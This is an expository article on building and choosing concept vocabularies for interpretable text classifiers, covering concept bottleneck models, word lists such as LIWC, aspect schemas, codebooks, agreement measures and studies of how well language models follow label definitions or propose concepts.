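# Generating and selecting concept vocabularies for text tasks

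## What is a concept vocabulary for text, and what is it used for?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, for example marking a restaurant review as "positive" or "negative", or an email as "legitimate" or "fraudulent". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn the text into long lists of numbers and compute the label from those. A single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognise, so looking inside the network gives a restaurant owner little idea why a review was labelled negative. Concept-based models instead compute the label from named properties, such as "praises the food" or "complains about the service".

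A concept vocabulary is the set of named properties available to such a model. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, uses the term for the chosen concepts together with their meanings. An explanation cannot include a property outside the vocabulary, even one that mattered a lot to the person who wrote the review.

### Concepts as functions

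A concept in this sense is a rule that gives every text a value. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that maps each input to a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means absent, 1 means present and anything between expresses a degree. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) allows any real number.

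Feng and colleagues also distinguish concepts from keyphrases. "Diabetes" is a keyphrase, and it doesn't specify what value a doctor's note should get if the patient's mother has diabetes, or if the patient had it during a pregnancy ten years ago. The question "Does the patient currently have diabetes?" is a concept because it makes clear that neither case counts.

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) defines each concept with a full scoring rule. Each concept has a name, a description, a question to ask of the text, the permitted answers, a guide to when each answer applies, and a table that converts answers into numbers. One example, for product reviews, is "build quality". A review that calls the product sturdy scores +1, one that calls it flimsy scores −1, and one that leaves this unclear scores 0.

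A concept's value on a text x is its concept score, written φ(x). A vocabulary of k concepts turns each text into k scores. Designers usually pick these concepts from a larger candidate pool, which has no natural limit for text. Feng and colleagues point out that even "smoking status" has endless variants, such as whether the patient has quit and the broader concept of substance use.

### One review, four concepts

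The standard way to use a concept vocabulary is in a concept bottleneck model. A function g maps the input x to concept scores, and a second function f maps the scores to the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The model is called a bottleneck because information about the input can reach the label only through the scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the approach and brought it into modern deep learning.

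Systems for recognising faces and animals used this idea in 2009, before it had its name, but ordinary neural networks later overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed on two image tasks that a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy much. Their best bottleneck models had slightly lower error than a standard network on knee x-rays, and their best one for bird photographs misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

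A text example is the review "The pasta was superb and the room was lovely, but our waiter was rude." *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a collection of restaurant reviews, has a suitable small vocabulary. Crowdworkers judged the food, service, ambiance and noise of each meal as positive, negative or unknown, which becomes +1, −1 or 0. The example below uses invented scores and weights to predict whether the review is positive overall.

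| Concept | Score on this review | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Service | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Ambiance | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The model multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and adds a constant, here 0.2, that is the same for every review. The total is 1.5. A fixed S-shaped curve, the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns the total into a probability:

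P(positive | x) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₖφₖ(x))

For this review, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model gives "positive" a probability of 82%. The weights θ come from training on labeled reviews. If the target were a star rating, the model could output the weighted sum directly.

The last column of the table explains the prediction for this one review: the pasta raised it by 2.0, the waiter lowered it by 1.5, the room raised it by 0.8, and noise contributed nothing because the reviewer never mentioned it. Each number is the concept's weight multiplied by its score, which is how *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) measures a concept's contribution. The weight column explains the model's behaviour over the whole dataset. Changing food from bad to good changes the total by 4.0 in any review, while the same change in noise changes it by 1.0. This comparison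 is fair only because all four concepts use the same scale.

Anyone can also work out how a different review would have changed the prediction. If the waiter had been friendly, the total would have risen to 4.5 and the probability to 99%. If the waiter had still been rude and the pasta had been bad, the total would have fallen to −2.5 and the probability to about 8%. But if the reviewer had added that the bill was twice the menu price, the four scores and the 82% probability would have stayed the same, because none of the four concepts covers price.

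### Hard and soft scores

The scores in the table are hard, meaning that each is one of a few definite answers. A soft score is a graded number, such as 0.7. One way to get a soft score is to ask a language model whether the concept applies and record the probability it gives to "yes". Another is to use text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. Sun and colleagues embed both the concept's wording and the review, and use the dot product of the two lists as the score. This takes much less computation than asking a language model about every pair of concept and text, but it measures similarity, which is only a loose guide to whether the concept applies. For example, a review that praises the staff for their kindness may lie fairly close to the phrase "rude service", since both are about staff.

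Most of the models that Knab and colleagues surveyed use continuous scores, which are easier to train with and can express degree. But these scores can also carry information about things other than the concept. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person would score "gray breast" as 0 for a bird without one, but a continuous score may be 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is gray. The second step of the model can then use that 0.2 to help predict the species. In the restaurant case, "complains about the service" might get 0.2 on a review that complains only about the price. The formula would then use the service concept to pick up general negativity, and the explanation would wrongly attribute the effect to complaints about the service.

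Researchers call this information leakage. One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second step, as in the hard concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding discards the hints, but it also discards any real information about how strongly a concept applies.

A hard score of zero is also ambiguous. Knab and colleagues note that it can mean weak evidence, a definite no, or no information. In Ludan and colleagues' scheme, a product review gets 0 for build quality if it praises one aspect of the build and condemns another, or if it never mentions build. Under the same scheme, a restaurant review that praises the starter and criticizes the main course would get 0 for food quality, as would one that discusses only the view.

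### What people do with the explanations

Knab and colleagues list three uses of a bottleneck model: explaining predictions, correcting them, and debugging the model.

Correction works because the label depends only on the scores. If a reviewer writes that the waiter was "wickedly funny" and the model scores service at −1, the owner can change the score to +1 and get a new prediction without retraining. Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist doing the same when the model mistakes an x-ray artefact for a bone spur. They caution that the edit changes a value inside the model, so the model's response is not evidence about cause and effect in the world. A model can rely heavily on swelling to predict arthritis even if swelling does not cause it.

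Concept names help with debugging. Ludan and colleagues had a language model build a vocabulary for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the concepts concerned only one of the two sentences. Their names revealed a flaw that researchers already knew the dataset had, which is that a classifier can guess the answer without comparing the sentences.

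Evidence is mixed on whether concepts improve people's decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. In the first, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent with the help of a model whose six concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". They were right 76% of the time alone, 81% when they saw only the model's label, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, but the difference between the last two figures is not significant. The concepts did help on emails that the model got wrong, where 68% of participants' answers were right with the concepts, against 55% with the label alone. Editing the concepts brought no measurable gain.

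The second study used photographs of two sparrow species and concepts such as "striped chest". About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did so. Those who did reached 86% accuracy, against 79% for people who saw only the label, but the difference is barely significant and the participants who chose to edit may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be easy to identify and as objective as possible. That is plausible, but participants were also more familiar with one task than the other, so we cannot tell from these studies how much of the contrast arises because "time pressure" is a vague concept.

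### Why text is harder than birds

The first bottleneck models used existing vocabularies. For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten variables that radiologists assess when they grade arthritis. For birds, they took attributes such as wing colour and beak shape from an existing dataset of 11,788 photographs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that Koh and colleagues tidied this dataset by keeping 112 of its 312 attributes and using a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same values. For example, if most photographs of a crow species were labelled as showing black wings, all of them were given that label.

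A majority vote over all four-star reviews would erase the differences that concepts are meant to record, because one reviewer may praise the food while another dislikes it but likes the view. Texts also have no agreed list of parts to start from, like a bird's wings and beak. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, describe useful text concepts as specific to the task, built out of other concepts and dependent on context, and therefore hard to list in advance.

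Almost any sentence can name a concept, such as "mentions a birthday", "sounds like a regular customer" or "compares the place with its rivals". Researchers disagree about what form a concept should take. Ludan and colleagues mention an earlier system that treated every phrase in the data as a concept and produced hundreds of thousands of concepts. By contrast, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses simple adjectives to recognise hate speech, partly because language models can reliably judge whether an adjective fits a text.

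Researchers have also studied text less than images. More than 80% of the papers in the survey by Knab and colleagues cover only images, so some methods for building vocabularies have been tested on photographs but rarely or never on text.

### Where vocabularies come from, and what makes a good one

Vocabularies have three main sources. People can write them, as Abraham and colleagues did when they chose four aspects of a meal. Language models can also propose them. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT for concepts that go with each label and collected between 208 and 476 per dataset. Finally, an algorithm can extract unnamed features from data. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pool of features found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a dense vector as a few active features from a large learned set), selects a small part of the pool and names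 the features last.

Whatever the source, researchers judge the result by a handful of criteria:

- Discriminativeness is how well a concept's scores separate texts with different labels; "food" does this for restaurant reviews and "mentions a table" hardly does.
- Redundancy is overlap between concepts, so that "tasty dishes" adds little once the model has "food", and training may split the weight between the two in an arbitrary way.
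- A leaky concept restates the label it is meant to explain, as "the review is positive" does here (a different fault from the information leakage of soft scores, though the literature uses one word for both).
- Completeness is how much of the information needed for the prediction the vocabulary carries, and the reviewer's complaint about the bill shows a gap in it.
- A concept is meaningful if people understand its name and would largely agree on which texts it fits.

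Authors combine these criteria in different ways. For instance, *Concept Layers* (2025) requires a set of concepts to capture the core ideas of a body of text, keep distinct ideas apart, and preserve enough of the variation between texts.

The criteria also conflict. Adding concepts tends to raise both completeness and redundancy. The concept "the review is positive" fails only one of the five criteria, the one about leakage. It separates the labels almost perfectly, contains nearly all the information needed for the prediction, and is clear to any reader.

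## Where do hand-made vocabularies come from, and how well do they hold up?

People were writing concept vocabularies for text decades before the first concept bottleneck model. Psychologists and political scientists wanted to count themes in speeches, diaries and newspapers, and companies wanted to know what their customers liked. Three traditions came out of this work. A lexicon defines a concept by a list of words. An aspect schema divides a subject such as restaurants into a few parts and records the writer's opinion of each. An annotation codebook gives rules that a reader applies to every text.

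### Lexicons: a concept as a list of words

Philip Stone and colleagues built the General Inquirer at Harvard in the 1960s. Its dictionary sorts words into categories such as "positive" and "negative", and the program counts how many words of a text fall into each one. Later tools usually report the count as a percentage:

φ(x) = 100 × (words of x that are on the list) ÷ (all words of x)

The example review from the previous section, "The pasta was superb and the room was lovely, but our waiter was rude", has 14 words. If the positive list contains "superb" and "lovely" and the negative list contains "rude", the review scores 14.3 for positive and 7.1 for negative. This takes no training data, and anyone with the lists can reproduce the score and see which words produced it. But a plain count ignores context, so "our waiter was never rude" also adds to the negative score.

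LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues began in the 1990s, covers categories such as sadness, family and focus on the past. A word can belong to several categories, as "cried" does to both sadness and focus on the past. An entry can also be a stem, such as "hungr*", which matches "hungry" and "hungrier". For early versions, the developers gathered candidate words from sources such as thesauruses and kept a word in a category if two of three judges agreed it belonged there.

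Other lexicons start from a theory. In 2009, Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which has word lists for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They used it to compare sermons by liberal and conservative preachers. Because a preacher may mention obedience to attack it, they also had people read the matching passages and judge whether the preacher endorsed or rejected the value.

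Empath, by Ethan Fast, Binbin Chen and Michael Bernstein (2016), automates most of the list-writing. A user supplies a few seed words, such as "bleed" and "punch" for violence, a model trained on 1.8 billion words of fiction finds related words, and crowdworkers remove those that don't fit. On categories that both tools cover, Empath's scores correlate with LIWC's at 0.906. This is good evidence that a machine can reproduce a hand-made list with little manual work, but weaker evidence that either list measures the concept, because both could contain the same errors.

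In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found mistakes of this kind when they applied the Harvard dictionary's negative list, which descends from the General Inquirer, to annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. In these reports, 73.8% of the list's matches were words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "capital", "board" and "liability". Some of the errors were also systematic. "Mine", "cancer" and "crude" mostly indicate a company's industry, so a mining company would score as more negative than a software company with the same results.

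Loughran and McDonald then wrote a list of 2,337 words that are negative in financial reports. Companies that used more of these words tended to have lower stock returns in the days around the filing, while the Harvard list showed no consistent pattern. The Harvard list was written for a different kind of text, which nobody could tell from its scores alone. But Loughran and McDonald could find the fault by reading the list, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

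Word lists are less competitive than they were, though the gap depends on how much information the alternative is given about the categories. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, compared methods for classifying what one political actor did to another, using 15 categories such as "aid", "threaten" and "protest". A 2017 program that relies on dictionaries and sentence patterns had a macro-F1 of 0.463. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories.) Four small open-source language models averaged 0.457 when given only the category names, but reached 0.633 when given full definitions, rules and examples.

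### Aspect schemas: a subject divided into parts

A single sentiment score for a restaurant review combines opinions of the food with opinions of the service. Aspect-based sentiment analysis instead records an opinion about each part of the subject. An influential schema comes from SemEval-2014, a competition for language researchers, which divided restaurant reviews into food, service, price, ambience and a leftover category for anecdotes. Each aspect that a sentence mentioned could be positive, negative, neutral or "conflict", which covers mixed opinions of the same aspect, such as loving the starter but hating the main course.

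CEBaB, the restaurant dataset from the previous section, has a slightly different schema. Abraham and colleagues left out price, made noise an aspect of its own, and allowed only positive, negative and unknown. They started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable and built the dataset in three phases:

1. Crowdworkers edited the reviews, each time with one goal, such as making the food negative while leaving everything else as it was. This brought the total to 15,089 texts.
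2. Five workers labelled each aspect as positive, negative or "can't tell". A label stood if at least three of the five chose it.
3. Five workers gave each full text a rating from one to five stars.

Workers rarely failed to reach a majority on an aspect (1.5% of the food labels and 0.8% of the noise labels), and the majority label matched the editing goal in 99% of the edits. Only 88% of the texts got a majority star rating, although a majority is also harder to reach with five options than with three.

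The edits also show how much each aspect matters to readers. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the star rating by an average of 1.84, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise, so all four concepts are worth including. But reviewers often say nothing about some of them. The majority label was "unknown" in 62% of cases for noise and 19% for food. The vocabulary also lacks a concept for price, and reliable labels for the other concepts cannot make up for that.

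A schema is also specific to its subject, and none of the restaurant aspects carries over to film reviews. For those, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, used acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, and then asked ChatGPT for additions. They also point out that labelling text is expensive because an annotator may have to read a whole document to label one concept.

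### Codebooks: a concept as a set of rules

Social scientists write codebooks to settle unclear cases in advance, such as whether a crowd fighting the police is a riot. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) divides a codebook entry into a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications about what counts and what does not, and examples of both.

One of their codebooks covers political violence in Pakistan. It defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that turns violent. A clarification adds that neither group may be a state force. In one borderline example, a mob beat up police officers during a raid on a gambling den. The codebook classifies this as a "violent political demonstration" because the police were involved, though most people would call it a riot.

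Other researchers would set a concept's boundaries differently. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four definitions of "protest", from the Automated Content Extraction program (ACE), the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), CAMEO (a scheme for coding events by machine), and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protests in the United States.

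| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | No, a "large number" | No, at least three | Yes, implicitly | Yes |
| Protesters are violent | Yes | No | Yes, as a riot | Yes |
| Labour strike | Yes | No | Yes, as a subclass | Not coded |
| Online protest | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |

Different projects therefore give different but equally correct labels to a news report about young people smashing shop windows. A researcher who thinks peaceful crowds encourage others to speak out needs a definition that excludes violence, but someone studying unrest in general does not.

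Researchers usually discover the borderline cases in pilot rounds. Several coders label the same small sample and ask, for example, whether strikes count as protests or how many people make a protest. The researcher adds a rule for each question, and the coders try again. But *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers often settle definitions in conversation and that the final codebook may not include what they agreed. A coder who joins later, whether a person or a language model, then works from incomplete rules.

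### Measuring agreement

To find out whether the rules work, researchers check how often two coders give the same answer. Raw agreement is misleading because coders sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of "yes" answers as before but scattered them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two coders read 100 reviews and decide whether each "complains about the service" (the numbers are invented):

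| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 85 reviews, so pₒ = 0.85. By chance, both would answer "yes" on 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of the reviews and "no" on 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, so pₑ = 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

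The correction matters when a concept is rare. Suppose that for "complains about the noise" both coders answer "yes" on 2 reviews, each answers "yes" alone on 4 others, and both answer "no" on the remaining 90. Raw agreement rises to 92%, but kappa falls to 0.29. Nearly all the agreement is on reviews where both coders answered "no", and they agree on only 2 of the 10 reviews where at least one of them saw a complaint.

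A high kappa shows that coders apply a rule consistently, but they can consistently apply a bad rule. For example, if a codebook should exclude riots but doesn't, two careful coders will agree in wrongly including them.

### A hate speech scale that models disagreement

Kappa treats all disagreement as error, so it is poorly suited to a concept like hate speech, because people differ in what they find hateful even after training. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) estimated the differences between annotators and removed them from the scores.

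They first drew on US hate crime law and research into speech that leads to violence to define a scale with eight levels, with support for genocide at the top, neutral speech at zero, and speech that supports a group below zero. They then read social media comments by hand to collect reference examples. Annotators answered ten narrower questions about each comment rather than placing it on the scale directly. The questions covered, for example, whether the comment was disrespectful, insulted or dehumanised a group, or called for violence, and each had several ordered answers.

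Hate speech makes up 1% or less of online comments, so a random sample would have contained very little of it. Kennedy and colleagues instead gave 54 million comments a rough score and sampled across the range of scores. About 10,000 crowdworkers labelled 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, with four workers per comment. The workers' batches overlapped, so the researchers could compare workers who never saw the same comment.

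A statistical model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, combines the answers. In its standard form, it predicts the odds that an annotator picks answer k rather than the next lower answer:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be before people answer that question with a high value, α is the annotator's reluctance to give high answers, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of that particular step. Take a comment with θ = 1, a question with δ = 0.5 and a step with τ = 0. An annotator with α = −0.5 has log-odds of 1 and picks the higher answer about 73% of the time. A more reluctant annotator with α = 1.5 has log-odds of −1 and picks it about 27% of the time. They will often disagree, yet the model can give the comment the same θ whichever of them reads it.

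Kennedy and colleagues argue that this replaces agreement statistics as the test of quality. Their argument holds for annotators who are consistently strict or lenient, but it is less convincing when annotators disagree because they understand the question differently, since one number per person cannot represent that difference.

The final step resembles a concept bottleneck. Given the text of a comment, a neural network predicts the answers to the questions. The Rasch formula then turns those answers into a hate speech score, so the answers explain the score.

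### Do language models follow the codebook?

A language model can now apply a codebook in place of human coders. It may follow the codebook's definition of "riot", or it may use the word's everyday meaning. Both give the same answer on most texts, so you can't tell from accuracy which one the model used. This is a serious problem for a concept vocabulary, because if the model used the everyday meaning, an explanation would show one definition while the scores followed another.

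Researchers test whether a model follows definitions or label names by attaching definitions to the wrong names. If the definition of a rally is paired with the name "march", a model that follows definitions should label rallies as marches. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* with three political codebooks, using ten reassignments and 1,000 texts for each codebook. On US protests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definition 11% of the time and kept the original label 56% of the time. On sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%. Most of its other answers matched neither, so the conflicting definitions disrupted the model's labelling more often than they guided it. In a smaller test, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B also kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition on all three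 codebooks.

Training on human-labelled examples can raise a model's accuracy without making it follow a codebook's definitions more closely. Halterman and Keith reported in 2024 that such training raised Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistan codebook from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues found that similar training made two models keep the original labels more often on every codebook, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but reliably increased how often they followed the definitions in only one of six cases, by 2 points. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning how past coders used the labels, which does not help someone who has just changed a definition.

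Swapping names is a harsh test, since no real codebook calls a rally a march. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving nine models definitions of related concepts, such as hate speech where the dataset was about general toxicity. The models did respond to these definitions. Narrow definitions that require an attack on a protected group made them flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definitions made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. A definition seems able to widen or narrow the everyday meaning of a name, but rarely to replace it.

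However, giving the correct definition raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%, compared with giving the name alone. When a model was wrong with the name alone, adding definitions, examples or automatically tuned prompts corrected the answer 34.8% of the time. The models' stated confidence didn't reveal when a definition was wrong, since it averaged between 85% and 91% under every definition. Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset, which suggests comparing the two as a simple check before labelling thousands of texts.

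Definitions matter more when a label's everyday meaning is little help. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the label definitions given to GPT-4 and three smaller models. They appear to have scored the answers against the original labels, so a model whose answers didn't change after the swap would have kept its score. GPT-4's score (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) fell only from 0.83 to 0.74 on the familiar task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It fell by about half, from 0.35 to 0.17, when the labels were four kinds of well-being in posts about mental health.

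The same goes for fine distinctions. In the scheme that He and colleagues used, a hunger strike is a threat if someone announces it, a protest if it takes place and a concession if it ends. The full codebook barely helped models tell conflict from cooperation, where macro-F1 rose from 0.893 to 0.914, but it produced the large gain on the 15 categories. The models' answers were still unstable. When He and colleagues listed the same entries in reverse order, 21.2% of the answers changed, but this instability was not visible in the average accuracy, which only moved from 0.619 to 0.625. The best system they compared scored 0.824. It was an older system for which researchers had turned the codebook into separate hand-written statements and a decision tree.

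Examples can help definitions take effect. When Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the Pakistan codebook but left the old labels on the examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B scored 0.370 against the new rules. Relabelling the examples to match raised the score to 0.739. Anyone who revises a concept's definition should therefore revise its examples too. These experiments used models released between 2023 and early 2025, many of them small, so it is unknown how far the results apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

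### Labour, comparability and transfer

Hand-made vocabularies are slow to build. CAMEO took about six months, with three to six people working on it at various times. Halterman and Keith (2025) estimate that a traditional project needs a year to win a grant, six months to write the codebook and another six to label the texts. They recommend instead spending two weeks on the definition, one day on labelling by hand, and about $10 on a language model to label the rest.

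Building a vocabulary by hand is most worthwhile when results have to be comparable. Researchers can directly compare numbers from two studies that use the same LIWC category, but not from studies with separately generated concepts. A vocabulary that comes from a theory also makes negative results informative. If the "purity" words don't distinguish two groups of sermons, that counts against a prediction someone made beforehand, whereas a researcher will probably just drop a concept proposed for a single study if it fails.

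But a shared vocabulary allows comparison only where its words mean the same thing, and the financial word lists show how badly that can fail. Reliability figures don't transfer between domains either. People agreed almost unanimously on the labels for food and service in CEBaB's restaurant reviews, but that is little evidence of whether they would agree on "service" in complaints about a bank.

Later statistical corrections can't repair a poor definition. Suppose a model marks 30% of news articles as protests, and on a hand-labelled sample it marks 5 percentage points more than the human coders did. A standard correction subtracts the 5 points and gives 25%. This works if the human labels are right. But if the codebook should have excluded riots and didn't, the human coders counted riots too, and the corrected figure is still too high. In simulations, Halterman and Keith found that a more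 accurate model narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove this bias.

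## What do language models propose when asked for concepts once?

A language model can write a pool of candidate concepts in minutes, whereas people may need months. For DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries with 14 labels such as "plant", "artist" and "building", Sun and colleagues needed one ChatGPT request per label and could make all 14 on OpenAI's free website.

The concepts a model proposes depend heavily on what the prompt contains. Some prompts give the model only the label names, and others include texts from the dataset. All the systems below ask for concepts without later showing the model the classifier's mistakes.

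### Prompts with label names

Sun and colleagues' system, CB-LLM, prompts ChatGPT with the name of a label and four sample concepts written by the researchers. For negative film reviews, the samples include "Flat or one-dimensional characters" and "Lack of emotional impact", and the prompt asks for 100 other important features that are often present in a negative movie rating. The prompt includes no reviews. For Yelp, where people review all kinds of businesses, the prompt also lists 12 categories, including food, medical, media and electronic devices.

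The researchers asked for 100 concepts per label for film and Yelp reviews, 50 for each of four news topics, and 30 for each DBpedia label. They describe no filtering, and the totals suggest there was none. For film reviews, 100 proposals and four samples for each of the two labels make 208 concepts, exactly the size of the final vocabulary. The same calculation gives the correct totals for news (216) and DBpedia (476), but not for Yelp, which has 248 concepts instead of 208.

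CB-LLM scores concepts by embedding similarity and then corrects the scores using the labels. It sets a concept's score to zero on every training text whose label differs from the one the concept was listed under. It also sets negative scores to zero. A network then learns to produce the corrected scores. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.1% on film reviews and from 93.1% to 98.1% on Yelp. On all four datasets, accuracy was within one percentage point of that of RoBERTa (a standard language model from 2019) trained without concepts.

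However, the correction puts information about the label into the concept scores. "Overpriced" is on the negative list, so a positive review with a complaint about the price of the wine scores zero on that concept. The network learns to score "Overpriced" highly only when the whole review is negative. Even badly chosen concepts could encode the label this way, so the network's accuracy is weak evidence that the vocabulary is good.

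Crowdworkers also rated how well concepts matched the texts on which they scored highest. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a system that used Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to score concepts, though the two tied at 3.47 on film reviews. The workers saw only the five most strongly active concepts per dataset, so they did not rate most of the vocabulary.

### Adding to a human list

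Tan and colleagues started from concepts that people had already chosen and labelled. Their system, C3M, uses ChatGPT (the GPT-4 version) to add to that list. For films, they gave ChatGPT the four human-chosen aspects, such as acting and storyline, and asked for additional features that help to judge whether a movie is good. ChatGPT added soundtrack, directing, background setting and editing, and the researchers kept all four.

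For restaurants, they started from CEBaB's four aspects. ChatGPT added nine concepts, and the researchers dropped the three that reviews mentioned least often:

| Added concept | Negative | Positive | Unknown | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 3.7% | 32.0% | 64.2% | Yes |
| Menu variety | 2.9% | 30.8% | 66.2% | Yes |
| Waiting area | 3.3% | 14.0% | 82.7% | Yes |
| Price | 8.8% | 6.5% | 84.7% | Yes |
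| Waiting time | 7.1% | 7.5% | 85.5% | Yes |
| Cleanliness | 0.7% | 7.5% | 91.8% | Yes |
| Kids-friendly | 0.2% | 6.6% | 93.2% | No |
| Parking | 0.7% | 1.3% | 98.0% | No |
| Wi-Fi | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.4% | No |

The additions include price, which CEBaB lacks. The percentages come from ChatGPT, which labelled each review after seeing three human-labelled examples. Tan and colleagues found that its labels for the original aspects matched human labels 69% to 79% of the time on restaurants and 61% to 73% on films. The added concepts have no human labels, so nobody knows how accurate it was on those.

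It is also unclear whether the new concepts improved the predictions. A RoBERTa bottleneck model predicted star ratings with 71.0% accuracy using the four original concepts and 72.9% using ten. But the researchers had also added 2,000 training reviews and a training method that tolerates wrong labels. Ordinary RoBERTa, which uses no concepts, improved almost as much with the extra reviews, from 71.4% to 73.1%.

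### Contrasting two groups of texts

Neither of these prompts includes a text from the dataset, so the proposals can only reflect general ideas about films or restaurants. One remedy is to include labelled examples. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) does this but replaces the label names with group numbers. The prompt contains five texts from group 1 and five from group 0, and ends with "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which GPT-3 has to complete. Since the prompt doesn't identify group 1 as spam, for example, GPT-3 has to find the difference in the texts.

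The method has three steps:

1. A classifier learns to tell the groups apart, and most of the prompts use texts that it classifies with high confidence. Random texts may not show the difference clearly.
2. GPT-3 completes the sentence twice for each of 30 sets of texts, which gives 60 descriptions. The researchers cut each one off at the first comma or full stop. Otherwise GPT-3 tends to make two claims at once, such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical".
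3. A second model, UnifiedQA, tests every description on 400 random pairs of texts, and the five best descriptions survive.

For each pair, UnifiedQA answers whether the text from group 1, x₁, fits description s better than the text from group 0, x₀. It then answers again with the texts swapped. With V = 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the pair's score is:

½ × [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1]

A "yes" followed by a "no" scores 1, two identical answers score ½, and a "no" followed by a "yes" scores 0. A description that scores 1 on 240 pairs, ½ on 120 and 0 on 40 has an average of (240 + 60) / 400 = 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, so the average directly measures discriminativeness.

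Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the difference. They counted a success if one of the top five descriptions was close to a human one. A mid-sized GPT-3 model succeeded on 7% of the tasks without the third step. Adding that step, which only improves the choice among the same model's proposals, raised this to 31%. Training the same model on 302 example descriptions raised it to 61%, and using the largest GPT-3 model raised it to 76%.

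Some of the best descriptions captured what the label names don't reveal. In a dataset used to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences, the system described the "objective" group as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" group as quotes from film reviews. The dataset's original paper confirms that the sentences came from these sources, but at least four later papers had used it as a general test of subjectivity.

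In a set of text messages, the system found that spam had more hyperlinks. To check whether this mattered, Zhong and colleagues gave ten of their own work messages containing links to a classifier with 99% accuracy on the dataset. It marked all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links.

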